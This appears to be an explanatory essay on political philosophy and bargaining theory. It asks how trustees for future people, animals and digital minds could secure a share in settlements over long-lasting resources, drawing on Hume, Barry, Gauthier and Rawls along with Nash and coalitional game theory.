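# Trustees for future generations, animals and digital minds in settlements over the future

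## Who has no voice in a settlement over the future, and what is a trustee meant to do?

A settlement over the future is an agreement among powerful parties (states, companies, perhaps AI systems) about who will control resources that last for a very long time, such as land, energy or the matter in other star systems. Many of those whose lives the agreement will shape cannot take part in making it. These beings, called wards here, are future people, animals and possible digital minds, meaning computer-based systems that may have experiences or interests that count morally. A trustee is someone appointed by a legislature, a court or the parties to act for wards in the negotiation. Real offices of this kind have titles such as guardian, commissioner and ombudsman.

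Nobody has yet held a negotiation on this scale, but writers on the long-term future take the prospect seriously because so much still has no owner. Bostrom and Shulman (2023) point out in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* that the overwhelming majority of future resources lie in outer space, so today's borders and property rights offer no stable framework for dividing them. Tomasik (2013) argues in *Gains from Trade through Compromise* that a division would be easiest at the very beginning, before anyone launches the first self-replicating probes. In one ending of AI 2027, a scenario about the near future of AI, the United States gives a weaker Chinese AI resources in deep space in exchange for its cooperation. The Chinese AI gets a share because it has something to offer in return, which most wards do not.

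### Two blocs and an absent third

Suppose two powerful blocs, A and B, negotiate over 100 units of long-lasting resources. A third group, C, will live with the result but takes no part in the negotiation. C might be people born three centuries later, animals that A and B take with them, or digital minds that one bloc intends to run on its share. A and B each want as much as they can get, though they need not be cruel.

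The disagreement point is what each party gets if the talks fail. Say that without an agreement A and B would fight, that the fight would destroy 40 units, and that each could expect to come out of it holding 30. Neither bloc will then sign for less than 30. The surplus is what agreement adds to the total at the disagreement point, here 100 minus 60, or 40 units, and that is what the two blocs really bargain over. If they split it evenly, each ends up with 50. (Even halves are only the simplest rule, and bargaining theorists have proposed several others.)

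Threat power is the ability to make others worse off by refusing to agree or by acting against them. Both blocs already have some, since either can leave the other 20 units worse off by walking out. If A builds a weapon that would leave B with 10 units after a fight instead of 30, while A still keeps 30, the surplus rises to 60. An even split gives each side 30 on top of its fallback, so B gets 40 and A gets 60, 10 more than before, without A firing the weapon.

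Tomasik's own example has a different source of surplus. Deep ecologists, who want to keep wild ecosystems as they are, compete with animal welfarists, who want to end the suffering in them. Each side values total victory at 100 and defeat at 0, and has an even chance of winning, so fighting is worth 50 to each. A compromise could be worth about 60 to each because the sides care most about different things. The ecologists care most about diversity and large, majestic animals, and the welfarists about the number of creatures in pain, so the welfarists can concentrate on the insects that the ecologists would miss least. The wild animals are wards in this example, since they gain only because one of the bargainers happens to care about them and holds half the power.

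An impartial share is what a ward would get if everyone's interests counted equally, whatever their power. If C has as many members as each bloc, and they would benefit as much from every unit, C's impartial share is a third, or about 33 units. Different facts about C would change that figure, sometimes greatly. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) imagine that the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year. The same energy would then support 120 months of digital life for each month of human life, and weighing interests strictly equally would give nearly everything to the digital minds. So people who agree that C should have its impartial share may still disagree widely about its size.

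### Future people, animals and digital minds

Future people will one day be able to speak for themselves. They will judge the settlement and may try to undo it, but only after A and B have taken possession, and they have nothing to offer either bloc today. Present choices also affect which people will exist, a complication Shulman and Bostrom mention in passing, and a large settlement would surely have this effect. A trustee for future people therefore acts for whoever comes to exist, and could not list their clients even in principle.

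Animals exist now, but they will never be able to accept or reject a settlement. The political philosopher Brian Barry, in *Why Not Noah's Ark?* (1989), grants that people can train some animals to observe constraints, and can profit from it, but thinks it fanciful to treat this as the animals' half of a bargain. A trustee for animals has an easier job in one respect, because some of their interests are obvious. Barry argues that once we accept that bears suffer from bear-baiting, we have the basis for condemning it, and that asking what we would want if we were bears only adds confusion. A trustee also does not need to know exactly how to weigh animal suffering against human suffering to see that much of what people now do to animals could not be justified if animal suffering were given even modest weight.

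Digital minds are the hardest case, partly because it is unclear what belongs in the category. In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, a report for the research group Rethink Priorities, Shiller (2026) avoids the question of which systems have experiences by using five outward traits: stable goals, a coherent personality, the ability to act in an open-ended environment, the ability to learn and change, and general intelligence. A system need not have all five. Shiller describes digital minds as still largely hypothetical, but thinks there could be hundreds of millions by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, with a 95 per cent range that spans several orders of magnitude.

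The settlement may also create digital minds. If B plans to fill its share with data centres and A plans to fill its own with parkland, the line between their shares determines how many members C has. Digital minds may not stay weak, because software can be copied quickly and they could soon outnumber humans. Shulman and Bostrom observe that ordinary democratic principles would then entitle them to political control, including over the system of property rights. This gives A and B a prudential reason to treat some digital minds well, which they will never have for pigs. Bostrom and Shulman note that theories which base morality on agreement may give extra weight to AIs that could greatly help or harm us. Those theories would not give this extra weight to a digital mind that its owners could always keep harmless.

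### Two ideas of just terms

Whether C has any complaint against a 50-50 division depends on one's view of justice. Barry sorts these views into two families in *Theories of Justice*, the book that contains the essay on Noah's Ark. Under justice as mutual advantage, just terms are those that self-interested parties gain by accepting, given their power. Under justice as impartiality, just terms are those acceptable from a standpoint that ignores who holds power. Cross (2001), in *A Theory of Impartial Justice*, explains that in Barry's later version of the second view, people look for rules that nobody could reasonably reject, and any inequality must be justifiable to those who get least.

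On the first view, C is not a party. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism*, parties to the contract must be able to contribute to the social product or at least threaten its stability, which risks leaving animals and severely disabled people outside justice altogether. John Rawls described the result of bargaining from an unconstrained starting point as "to each according to his threat advantage". On the second view, a settlement that gives C nothing is hard to defend from the outset. Defenders of the first view, most prominently David Gauthier, have replies to Barry. In practice, justice as mutual advantage explains why A and B would keep their agreement but offers little guidance on C. Justice as impartiality provides a standard for what C ought to get, though it leaves open why A and B would hand it over.

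### What a trustee may hold

People who propose a trustee for C can mean very different roles. In the weakest, A and B must let the trustee speak before they sign, and perhaps must answer in writing, but they can still sign whatever they like.

If blocs A and B and C's trustee each have one vote and the majority decides, the trustee's vote matters only when A and B disagree. Each bloc may then need the trustee's support and has a reason to offer C something for it. When the blocs agree, majority rule can harm C. *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, warns that a majority could ban things it does not especially value even when a minority values them highly.

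A consent right goes further, making any settlement invalid unless the trustee agrees. Barry arrives at something like it through a thought experiment about a founding contract. If the contractors all pursue their own ends, the only way to guarantee the interests of animals is to count animals among "the parties whose assent is required". Nobody can cheat on an imaginary contract, but in a real negotiation A and B might carry out the division anyway and accept that it is invalid. The value of the veto then depends on what the other parties lose if they settle without the trustee's consent, such as recognition by other states or the obedience of their own courts.

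Owning property changes C's starting position. Suppose that before the talks open, C already owns 15 of the 100 units and the trustee manages them. A and B then have 85 to divide, and must buy any of the 15 they want. C also keeps the 15 if the talks collapse, provided that someone else is willing and able to stop A and B from seizing them, since C cannot.

### Instructions and judgement

The holder of any such office has to decide what to ask for, and political theorists distinguish two ways of doing so. A delegate follows the expressed preferences of the people they represent. A trustee, in the theorists' narrower sense of the word, follows his or her own judgement of what is best for those people. These two demands conflict. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation*, Hanna Pitkin, whose book *The Concept of Representation* (1967) set the terms of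 the modern discussion, argued that theorists should not try to reconcile them. Representatives need the freedom to act on their own understanding of their constituents' interests, but constituents need to be able to authorise them and hold them to account. When representatives go against their constituents' wishes, Pitkin would judge them by the reasons they give.

For wards, half of this arrangement is missing. Pigs cannot instruct or dismiss a trustee. Future people can condemn a bad trustee, but the trustee will probably be dead by then. Digital minds might well state preferences, but their makers may have chosen those preferences for them; Shulman and Bostrom ask whether it is objectionable to engineer new minds so as to ensure their consent. That leaves the trustee's judgement of the wards' real interests, and in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's assessment, Pitkin never gave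 an adequate account of how to identify such interests. One partial substitute for the missing half is a mandate, a set of instructions that bind the trustee, such as an order to refuse any settlement that leaves C with fewer than 20 units. A trustee under a mandate is to that extent a delegate, but of whoever wrote the mandate rather than of the ward.

### A speaker without power

If a trustee joins the talks between A and B with only a right to be heard, the disagreement point stays at 30 for each bloc and nothing for C. A and B still have 100 units to share if the trustee walks out, and neither bloc loses anything if the trustee objects to every clause.

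Tomasik writes that people may feel everyone deserves an equal say, but that compromises reflect power and "there seems no way around it". Shulman and Bostrom object that weights based on bargaining come close to "might makes right" and give no guidance to parties who want to help the vulnerable regardless of their bargaining power.

Those parties may be C's best hope. In Forethought's account, even if most people care little about the welfare of digital beings, a minority that does care could strike a bargain to improve it, so long as the improvement requires little from everyone else. But the minority has to give up some of what it already controls, and others can exploit its concern. In Forethought's example, Bob minds very much about the mistreatment of animals and Alice does not. Alice can threaten to mistreat a great many animals unless Bob gives her some of his resources, so Bob's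 concern for the animals puts them at risk.

A trustee can appeal to concern like Bob's wherever it exists, and may be able to tell Bob things he did not know about the animals. If blocs A and B have no such concern, they can listen to the trustee argue well for C's 33 units and still sign for 50 each.

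## Does a theory of justice based on agreement have room for trustees?

If justice comes from agreement, blocs A and B wrong C by taking everything only if C was a party to that agreement. Philosophers have debated who counts as a party mostly in relation to animals, severely disabled people and future generations. Those who would include them disagree about who should speak for them and why anyone should.

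### Why the weak fall outside

In *Of Justice*, part of his 1751 enquiry into morals, David Hume argued that people need rules of property only in certain conditions, which philosophers now call the circumstances of justice. Where everyone has more than enough, nobody has a reason to mark off what is theirs. The same holds where everyone cares as much for their neighbours as for themselves. At the other extreme, the survivors of a shipwreck may seize whatever will keep them alive, and a good man who falls among ruffians has to arm himself with any sword he can reach. Ordinary life lies in between. Goods are limited but labour can increase them, and people favour themselves but can see what they gain from fair dealing.

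Hume then adds a condition about power. He imagines a species living among us that can reason but is so weak in body and mind that it could never make us feel its resentment. Humanity would oblige us to treat these creatures gently, he says, but we would owe them no justice, and they could own nothing, since they would keep their possessions only for as long as we allowed it. He thinks this is plainly our relation to animals. The imaginary species is excluded from justice because it is weak, even though it can reason. A digital mind that its owners could always switch off would be excluded too, however clever it was. Hume's argument also implies that C does not really own the 15 units it might have before the talks open if A and B can take them at no inconvenience to themselves.

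Hume knew that people abuse this line of thought. He writes that Europeans were "tempted to imagine" that they stood in the same relation to American Indians, and threw off all restraints of justice and even of humanity. Barry thinks Hume explained rather well when moral constraints will actually hold people back, and cites the near-extermination of native peoples in Australia as further evidence.

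In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), his defence of mutual advantage, David Gauthier openly draws the same boundary as Hume. In a passage quoted by Sugden (2019), in *Hume’s theory of justice and Vanderschraaf’s Vulnerablity Objection*, he accepts that animals, the unborn and people with severe disabilities from birth "fall beyond the pale of a morality tied to mutuality". Van Schoelandt (2022), *Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage*, gives the philosopher Peter Vallentyne's summary of the reason: able adults can get whatever these beings offer without their cooperation. Gauthier expected some readers to find this hard to accept and advised them to trust the theory over their intuitions.

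In *A challenge to contractarianism*, Eggers calls it misguided to think that a pig is excluded because it cannot sign anything, since modern contractarians such as Gauthier have in mind a purely hypothetical agreement that nobody signs. On Gauthier's view, the parties leave out those who can neither help nor harm them. A trustee can speak for a ward but does not give the ward the ability to help or harm the parties, so the reason for exclusion remains.

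### Aboard Noah's Ark

Barry's reply changes who takes part in the imaginary agreement. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls proposed that just principles are those people would choose in an "original position", behind a veil of ignorance that hides their own class, talents and prospects from them. Barry sees no reason in principle why the choosers could not include representatives of all sentient beings, negotiating aboard Noah's Ark without knowing which species they belong to. He admits that this sounds a little bizarre, but thinks it hardly more far-fetched than a meeting of everyone who has ever lived or ever will, which the philosopher David Richards had already proposed. Barry thinks animals need a veto when every contractor is self-interested, and in this version their representatives would hold one.

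Once the animals are represented, this is no longer a theory of mutual advantage. Gauthier's contractors have a place because each can benefit or harm the others. The animals' representatives can do neither, so they must be there to protect the animals' interests, which means that a party's place no longer depends on its power. A and B would also lose by the change, because they had 50 units each and would now have to give up some of them to get a third party's agreement. Self-interested blocs that knew their own strength would never adopt such a rule. Whoever designs the contract this way has decided beforehand that C counts, and so has already moved to justice as impartiality.

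The veil alone does not settle what C should get. A contractor with an equal chance of turning out to be A, B or C would get an average of 33⅓ units from either a division of 50, 50 and nothing or an equal three-way split, so one who cared only about the average would have no reason to prefer either. The contractor would prefer the equal split if they disliked risk, or if the first units did people more good than later ones. Peter Carruthers, in the lecture notes *Contractualism on animals (1)*, asks why a contractor would not gamble on being a slave-owner if the slaves were few. Silvers and Francis (2005), in *Justice through Trust*, make the related point that bargains among equals rule out exploitation only if one adds that the bargainers are averse to risk. With the power to withhold assent, by contrast, a representative who knows that they speak for C, and whose signature A and B need,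 faces no gamble and can refuse an offer of nothing.

### Who may come aboard

Rawls had each contractor choose on behalf of a family line instead of including future people as contractors. The contractors' concern for their descendants would then give later generations a claim. The head of a family thus acts as a sort of trustee, out of affection. Carruthers objects that not everyone has children, and that those without might gamble with the interests of future people. Another difficulty is that a citizen of bloc A may care intensely about grandchildren but hardly at all about people born three centuries from now, and most digital minds would belong to nobody's family.

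Rawls also argued that infants have a claim to equal justice because they could have taken part in the agreement but for "fortuitous circumstances", which in their case means that they have not grown up yet. Barry asks why a monkey or a dog cannot have a representative in the original position if a day-old infant can. Rawls was hesitant about animals. He thought cruelty to them wrong and believed that we owe them compassion, but he placed these duties outside the theory of justice because he could see no natural way to extend the contract to animals.

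Barry calls this "perhaps not an unreasonable place to come out", but notices that it has an odd result when combined with the family lines. If people now living did not care about their remote descendants, the only reason not to poison the planet those descendants will inherit would be that the poison would also hurt animals.

Richards included more people among the contractors than Rawls did but, like Rawls, he left out animals. His contractors are everyone who will ever live, including people with severe mental disabilities, since any contractor might turn out to have such a disability. He argues that animals lack the capacities for choice and control that would entitle them to a place, though he includes some humans who lack them too. He also says that whether someone is American or British is a matter of chance, but that being human rather than an animal is not chance in the same way.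 Barry finds the thought that he might have been a corgi at the court of Elizabeth II no harder to make sense of than the thought that he might have been a slave girl at the court of Rameses II, though both are nonsense if taken literally.

Richards does offer animals some indirect protection. His contractors know that people generally have some sympathy with animals, and that cruelty to animals is linked to cruelty to people. Barry replies that they should also know how patchy this sympathy is. It goes mainly to pets, and most of the suffering people inflict on animals is a by-product of pursuing profit or scientific publication. A ban on gratuitous cruelty would still allow chickens to be raised in broiler houses.

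T. M. Scanlon's version of the contract has no veil of ignorance, and its parties look for rules that nobody could reasonably reject, as in Barry's later theory. Scanlon considered letting trustees raise objections on behalf of beings that cannot reason. This role is the closest to a real trustee's, and it requires no bargaining power. If a rule would let people torment pigs for a trivial gain, the trustee can give the pigs' pain as a reason for rejecting it, and the other parties must find a better reason for keeping it.

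### Carruthers's objection

Carruthers considers whether some contractors could represent animals as a lawyer represents a child in court, and rejects the idea on several grounds. He argues that the animals' representatives would have no reason to settle for less than equal rights with humans, while common sense grants animals far less than that. He also argues that if animals get representatives, trees should too, because a tree also has a good of its own, even though it has no desires.

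His deeper complaint is that appointing trustees for animals gets the argument in the wrong order. People are supposed to learn what morality requires from the contract, so they cannot rely on a moral belief about animals while drawing it up. But they would have no reason to appoint a trustee for animals unless they already believed that animals count morally. He thinks Scanlon's version is no better, because rational agents who want rules for living together have no reason to reject rules that leave animals unprotected.

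*Contractualism and Animals*, a chapter of Carruthers's book *The Animals Issue*, starts from the simplifying assumption that no animals are rational agents, and the objection depends on it. Future people will be rational agents, and some digital minds might be. Carruthers therefore draws the boundary differently from Hume, who excludes even rational beings if they are weak enough. Someone could accept everything Carruthers says about pigs and still serve as trustee for a captive digital mind that can reason.

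The complaint about equal rights is fairly easy to answer. Barry points out, in discussing Richards, that contractors who do not know their own sex or nationality may still choose rules that treat men and women, or citizens and foreigners, differently. Similarly, a representative for pigs could press for an end to close confinement without asking for the vote, which a pig could not use. One can exclude trees by requiring the capacity to suffer, though that requirement is a moral judgement that the contract does not supply.

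The best answer to the deeper complaint is to admit that Carruthers is right and ask why this should count only against animals. Babies and people with advanced dementia are not rational agents either, yet Carruthers wants them to have moral standing. He argues first that most people care about their infants and aged parents as much as they care about anything, so rules that gave these relatives no standing would not last. Second, a person who could set aside sympathy for a baby might be able to set it aside for anyone, whereas a butcher can set aside sympathy for animals and still be a good father. Carruthers acknowledges that some communities have sanctioned infanticide and the killing of the old without falling apart, but he replies that those communities were held together by traditional beliefs we no longer share, and that many of them lived close to starvation.

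Both arguments protect the baby because of what adults feel or might become. Most people who think it wrong to hurt a baby would say that the baby matters for its own sake. That belief does not come from the contract, and anyone who relies on it to protect the baby will find it hard to explain why others may not rely on a similar belief to protect the pig. Carruthers partly concedes this. He says that the veil exists to shut out morally irrelevant facts, so if we agreed that species was irrelevant, we could write that in at the start, but we do not all agree. A contract theory can therefore include a trustee for animals, but the trustee cannot use that inclusion as evidence that animals count when arguing with someone who denies it.

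### Trust instead of bargaining

Silvers and Francis, writing about disabled people, think it is a mistake to picture the contract as a bargain, because bargaining suits people who are alike in strength and cunning. They report that the philosopher Martha Nussbaum rejects the obvious remedy for people who cannot reason or communicate well enough to take part, which is to give them a trustee guided only by their interests. Her reason is that trustees are also parties to the contract and have their own interests to bargain for. Without an independent way of knowing the interests of the people they represent, nobody can tell whether the trustees have betrayed them.

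Silvers and Francis agree that this fear is fundamental, and they add two worries. The first is that participation through a trustee is "by proxy and therefore figurative only", so the other parties may never really feel the presence of the people they are dealing with. They compare such trustees to union officials who have never worked on the shop floor. The second is that there would be pressure to appoint trustees for people who can speak for themselves, but only awkwardly, to make the talks go more smoothly. This second worry does not arise for pigs or for people born in three centuries, but it could well arise for digital minds whose way of speaking the blocs found tiresome.

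Silvers and Francis propose instead a contract that grows out of trust. They follow the philosopher Annette Baier in defining trust as accepting that another person has power over something you care about, confident that they will not use it to do harm. Baier's example is the handshake, in which each person puts their weapon hand in the other's control. Someone who cannot bargain can still trust and be trusted, and so can help to build the general confidence on which cooperation depends. Silvers and Francis require such agreements to be open to everyone, not to penalise people for being different, and to let the parties strengthen one another's commitment over time. Sheltered workshops, which employed disabled people on special terms, fail these conditions. They put blind people to work making brooms for much lower wages than ordinary employers paid, and disabled people lost confidence in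 the labour system as a result.

Eriksson (2022), in *Sharing with the vulnerable?*, doubts that trust can play this role. Able people can be trusting too, so a self-interested majority has little reason to make concessions in return for the extra trust that disabled people contribute, and some disabled people are not especially trusting. A settlement over the future faces a plainer difficulty, because trust needs two parties who exist at the same time. A dog can learn to trust its owner, but people not yet born cannot trust bloc A or withdraw their confidence when A lets them down. Silvers and Francis leave open whether animals are moral subjects. For future people, at least, the approach would still need someone to do the trusting on their behalf, and so would need the kind of trustee that Silvers and Francis hoped to avoid.

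### Could self-interest protect the weak without a trustee?

In *Justice as mutual advantage and the vulnerable*, Peter Vanderschraaf (2011) argues that critics of mutual advantage attribute to it an assumption it does not need. He calls this assumption the Contribution Requirement, which says that only those who can and do add to the surplus have a claim to any of it. Mutual advantage does require some penalty for people who could contribute but refuse. How to treat people who cannot contribute is a separate question, and Vanderschraaf tries to show that self-interested agents could settle it in favour of those people. He does this with the Provider-Recipient game, which also appears in his book *Strategic Justice* (2019).

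Eriksson describes a community whose members meet in pairs, with a new partner each round. Roles are assigned at random. A provider produces a good and decides how much of it to offer. An active recipient can accept the offer or refuse it, and a refusal destroys the good for both. An inactive recipient can do nothing, so the provider gives as much or as little as they like.

Taken by itself, a round with an inactive partner gives a selfish provider no reason to share. Vanderschraaf supplies the reason by making each member's record matter:

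- A member is innocent until they offer an innocent partner less than half, which makes them guilty.
- Providers offer half to every innocent partner, active or inactive, and nothing to a guilty one.
- Active recipients accept any offer from an innocent provider and refuse every offer from a guilty one, however generous.

A provider who keeps everything when paired with a helpless partner does well in that round but loses out afterwards. Other members give the offender nothing, and active recipients destroy whatever the offender produces when the two are paired.

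All members do better under this rule than under one that obliges them to share with active recipients only, because everyone is inactive some of the time. Eriksson cites a figure for an unlucky member who, as provider, always has inactive partners. This member still gains from sharing with everyone if they are inactive themselves for more than 0.2929 of the time. A short calculation reproduces this figure if satisfaction rises with the square root of what a person receives, so that a whole good is worth 1 and half a good is worth about 0.707. Sharing then lowers the provider's satisfaction by 0.293 and raises the recipient's by 0.707. Someone who is inactive for a proportion *p* of the time, and otherwise provides for inactive partners, gains from sharing when 0.707*p* is greater than 0.293(1 − *p*), or when *p* is greater than about 0.293.

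Eriksson's objection concerns people for whom *p* is 1. They never provide, so every share they receive is a pure loss to the others. Members would do better under a rule that covers the temporarily inactive and excludes the permanently inactive, if they can tell the two groups apart. Eriksson thinks this is usually rather easy with permanent and severe disability, and it is easier still with pigs. She adds that the right punishments can sustain almost any behaviour. Vanderschraaf still has to explain why self-interested people would set up punishments that make them share with those who can never repay them. Waiving the Contribution Requirement for people who cannot meet it brings in a moral premise from another theory of justice. Vanderschraaf accuses Gauthier of the same thing for letting his bargainers start out with property rights. In a later article in Swedish, Eriksson (2024) still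 finds that none of the replies to the objection solves the problem.

Sugden reaches a similar conclusion with a simpler game, modelled on British workers who collected money for sick colleagues before the welfare state. In each period one worker, picked at random, is sick, and the rest decide whether to contribute. Anyone who fails to help a colleague in good standing loses their own good standing until they next make a required contribution. The rule can also cover workers who fall sick like the others but can never contribute, by always counting them as in good standing. If there are few enough of them, every able worker still has an interest in following the rule.

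But Sugden denies that the able workers and the others benefit each other. Schemes like this start among people who can help each other, such as two farmers at harvest time, and nobody would start one with a partner who could never help back. He thinks the vulnerable are included later, when people extend the rule "everyone who is not sick should contribute" to "everyone who is not sick should contribute if they can", or when excluding anyone seems inhumane to them. After that, self-interest keeps people following the rule.

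If this is right, a trustee would matter most when the parties write the rule, since a group included early may easily stay included. But the game is a poor model of the settlement between A and B. In the game, the inactive recipient is safe because other people will use later rounds to punish anyone who cheats that recipient. A and B are dividing 100 units only once, and there may be nobody else powerful enough to refuse to deal with them afterwards.

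To show what such a model can establish, Van Schoelandt separates three complaints about mutual advantage. The first is that it cannot protect the vulnerable, which one working example is enough to refute. The second is that it does not guarantee protection. Critics who make this complaint argue that justice requires equal basic concern for everyone in every relevant situation, so a game in which the vulnerable do well under suitable conditions does not answer them. Van Schoelandt grants that mutual advantage offers no guarantee, and says its defenders must argue that a guarantee is too much to ask. The third complaint is that protection is possible but unlikely, and here he thinks the useful work is to find out which conditions make it more likely. This complaint is the most worrying one for wards. Vanderschraaf himself worries about the opposite danger, that without the Contribution Requirement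 his theory might include embryos and some animals and so be "too inclusive". The theory permits their inclusion but does not give anyone a reason to insist on it.

### Protection through someone else's power

Another contractarian proposal derives some protections for animals from self-interest alone. A being has rights of its own if it can adjust its behaviour to how people treat it and can make them lose more than they gain by treating it badly. Many dogs qualify, since a mistreated dog can bite or withhold its company. Mosquitoes do not, because they cannot stop biting in return for being spared. Cows have no right to life, but they get food and veterinary care for as long as they are useful, because a starved cow gives no milk.

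Animals that fail this test may still have what the proposal calls protectorate status. If people with rights care enough about an animal to punish anyone who harms it, and the punishment outweighs what the offender would gain, others have a reason to leave the animal alone. They owe that restraint to the protectors, and it lapses if the protectors lose interest or power. In North America today, where most people dislike pointless cruelty and eat meat, this status would protect animals from harm out of proportion to its benefit but leave most farming as it is. A majority could use the same device to police anyone whose way of life offended it, so the proposal limits the device to enforcing wishes that nearly everyone holds strongly.

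A trustee fits easily into this scheme, but as the protectors' agent. Suppose many citizens of bloc B would make trouble for their government if it signed away the interests of future people. C's trustee could then draw on those citizens' support. If the citizens cared only about the next two generations, their support would extend only to those generations' interests, whatever the trustee thought C deserved.

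### What the trustee's seat rests on

On Gauthier's view, C has no claim to a seat. A and B may admit a trustee if it suits them and remove the trustee when it no longer does. Protectorate status makes the seat more secure, because the seat then rests on the power of those who care about C. Carruthers would base a seat for babies on something similar, the feelings of rational adults, but would give pigs no seat.

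For Hume, and for Sugden following him, the seat would rest on humanity, which need not be a weak foundation. In Sugden's reading, Hume thinks a father is as strictly bound to look after his children as a debtor is to pay a debt, and the two obligations differ only in the feelings that produce them. Duties of humanity can also be made law. English law in Hume's day required every parish to relieve its destitute and care for pauper children, and funded this through local property taxes. The poor had a legal claim to this help even though they could not have bargained for it. A legislature could give C's trustee a seat on the same basis, though it could also take the seat away.

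Silvers and Francis would base a ward's standing on relationships of trust, which suits beings that live alongside the parties better than the unborn. Barry bases it on the ward's interests. In his view, C's trustee belongs in the negotiation because C can gain or lose by it, whether or not anyone in A or B cares about C. Of these views, only Barry's supports a claim to an impartial share for wards who are both powerless and unloved. But A and B can reject his premise without contradicting themselves, and they have reason to if they care only about their own shares.

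## Can a trustee without threat power change the terms of a bargain?

Suppose that A and B care only about their own shares, but a treaty, a court or their own voters oblige them to admit C's trustee to the talks. What the trustee can get for C then depends mostly on what A and B can do without the trustee's agreement, and on how each party fares if the talks fail. Bargaining theory gives rough figures for both.

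### Splitting the gains

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, asked what two people should expect to gain from a deal if both are rational, equally skilled at bargaining and fully informed about each other's wishes. He set out conditions that the answer should meet. The two should not settle for one deal if another would be better for both. If their positions are symmetric, they should gain equally. The deal should stay the same if options they would not have chosen are removed, or if either person's satisfaction is measured on a different scale. Nash proved that the only rule meeting all these conditions is to pick the deal with the largest product of the two people's gains, measured from the disagreement point.

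Suppose now that B is the weaker bloc. If the talks fail, a fight would destroy 50 of the 100 units, and A can expect to get 30, B 20 and C none. Suppose too that satisfaction is linear, so that each extra unit is worth as much to a party as the one before. If A and B can settle alone, they maximise (*a* − 30)(*b* − 20), where *a* and *b* are their shares and add up to 100. Their gains must add up to 50, and two numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal (25 × 25 is 625, while 20 × 30 is 600). So A and B each gain 25, which gives A 55, B 45 and C nothing, and the trustee's arguments don't enter the calculation.

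Nash limited his paper to cases in which neither person can affect the other's well-being without the other's consent. But A and B can decide C's whole future without C's consent. Kıbrıs (2008) explains in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* that, in the version for several parties, any negotiator can bring about disagreement alone. Every party in the model therefore has a consent right, so C cannot be included until the trustee gets a consent right.

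If the trustee has a consent right, the product to maximise becomes (*a* − 30)(*b* − 20)*c*. The surplus of 50 now splits into three equal gains of 16.7, so A gets 46.7, B gets 36.7 and C gets 16.7. C is as weak as before, but the consent right gives the trustee a legal form of threat power, because the trustee can now deny each bloc the 25 units it would have gained from a deal without C.

The 16.7 is a benchmark rather than a forecast. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, showed that two people who take turns making offers end up close to Nash's solution when they have only a slight incentive to hurry. Theory is less definite when three parties must all agree. Halko and Seppälä (2006), in *Ultimatum Game Experiments*, note that the three-player version of the game has many equilibria, so even fully rational parties could settle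 on quite different divisions.

### What each party falls back on

Wards often have something to lose from a breakdown. If C consists of animals living on the disputed land, a war might leave them 20 units worse off than they are now. C's disagreement payoff is then −20, the three disagreement payoffs add up to 30, and the surplus rises to 70. Each party gains 23.3, so A ends up with 53.3, B with 43.3 and C with 3.3. A and B keep almost everything because the trustee needs the deal more than before. If the loss were 25, the consent right would be worth nothing to C. A and B therefore have a reason to make the prospect of breakdown worse for C, much as Alice could exploit Bob's concern for animals.

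A guaranteed share, by contrast, raises C's fallback and lowers those of A and B. Suppose an outside power reserves 30 units for C whatever happens, so that A and B can fight over only the remaining 70. If the fight is as destructive as before and the odds are the same, their fallbacks shrink in proportion, to 21 and 14. The three fallbacks then total 65, leaving a surplus of 35. C gets its 30 plus a third of the surplus, or 41.7, if it also has a consent right over the whole settlement, and just the 30 if it doesn't.

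| Arrangement | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B can settle alone | 55 | 45 | 0 |
| Trustee has a consent right | 46.7 | 36.7 | 16.7 |
| Consent right, but breakdown costs C 20 | 53.3 | 43.3 | 3.3 |
| 30 units reserved for C, no consent right | 38.5 | 31.5 | 30 |
| 30 units reserved for C, plus a consent right | 32.7 | 25.7 | 41.7 |

The reserve helps C more than the consent right does, and having both helps C more than either alone, as long as someone enforces the reserve.

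The 30 and the 20 might be what A and B get if talks collapse into war. Or they might be outside options, which A and B could get by walking out, while the resources benefit nobody as long as talks continue. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An Outside Option Experiment*, argue that economists have often confused the two, and that an outside option should affect a deal only if someone would otherwise take it. Their laboratory results fitted this prediction well.

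On that reading all three parties start from zero, and a consent right gives each of them 33.3. A would not leave for 30, nor B for 20, so their outside options don't affect the split, and C gets twice as much as before. This seems reasonable for unclaimed asteroids if disagreement only causes delay. If the blocs mainly fear that war could break out at any moment, 16.7 is the better estimate of C's share.

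### When A and B can pay to settle without C

A and B might go ahead with a division that the trustee has vetoed and bear a loss for doing so. If this "bypass loss" is 12 units in total, A and B can have 88 between them without C's consent.

*Cooperative Games* (Serrano, 2007) describes two standard ideas from the theory of coalitions that show how this affects C. The first is the core, the set of divisions that no group of parties could improve on by leaving and acting alone. Since A and B can secure 88 on their own, any division in the core gives them at least 88 together and C at most 12. But the core doesn't guarantee that C gets anything. It also includes a division of 55, 45 and 0, because C cannot do better alone.

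A party's Shapley value is the average of what it adds to the group over all the orders in which the parties could join. C adds nothing when it joins first or second. When it joins last it adds 12 units, because its consent saves A and B the bypass cost. C joins last in two of the six possible orders, so its Shapley value is a third of 12, or 4 units. The values for A and B are 53 and 43.

One axiom of the Shapley value is that a player who contributes nothing to any coalition gets nothing. A trustee with only a right to speak is such a player. At the other extreme, if trustee C has a full consent right, A and B get no more than their fallbacks by settling without C. The bypass cost is then the whole surplus of 50, and C's share is a third of that, the familiar 16.7.

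*Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games* (Vohra and Ray, 2025) divides the gains differently, extending Nash's rule to groups that can walk out together. A group's threat sets a minimum on what the group must receive, but it is not subtracted before the parties share the gains. Nash's three-way split leaves A and B with 83.3 between them, less than the 88 they could have alone, so they would reject it. If they can divide the 88 however they like, the extended rule gives them exactly 88 and C the full 12.

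In the fuller version of the theory, the trustee, C, can do slightly better. A pair that walks out must also divide its takings by Nash's rule, which here would give A 49 and B 39. C then has to keep only one of them from leaving. If A gets 49 inside the deal, the other two can share the rest so that B has 35.5 and C has 15.5. This works only if B cannot persuade A to leave by offering it more than 49 of the pair's 88. In a negotiation between governments B very probably could, so the core's limit of 12 looks safer to me than 15.5.

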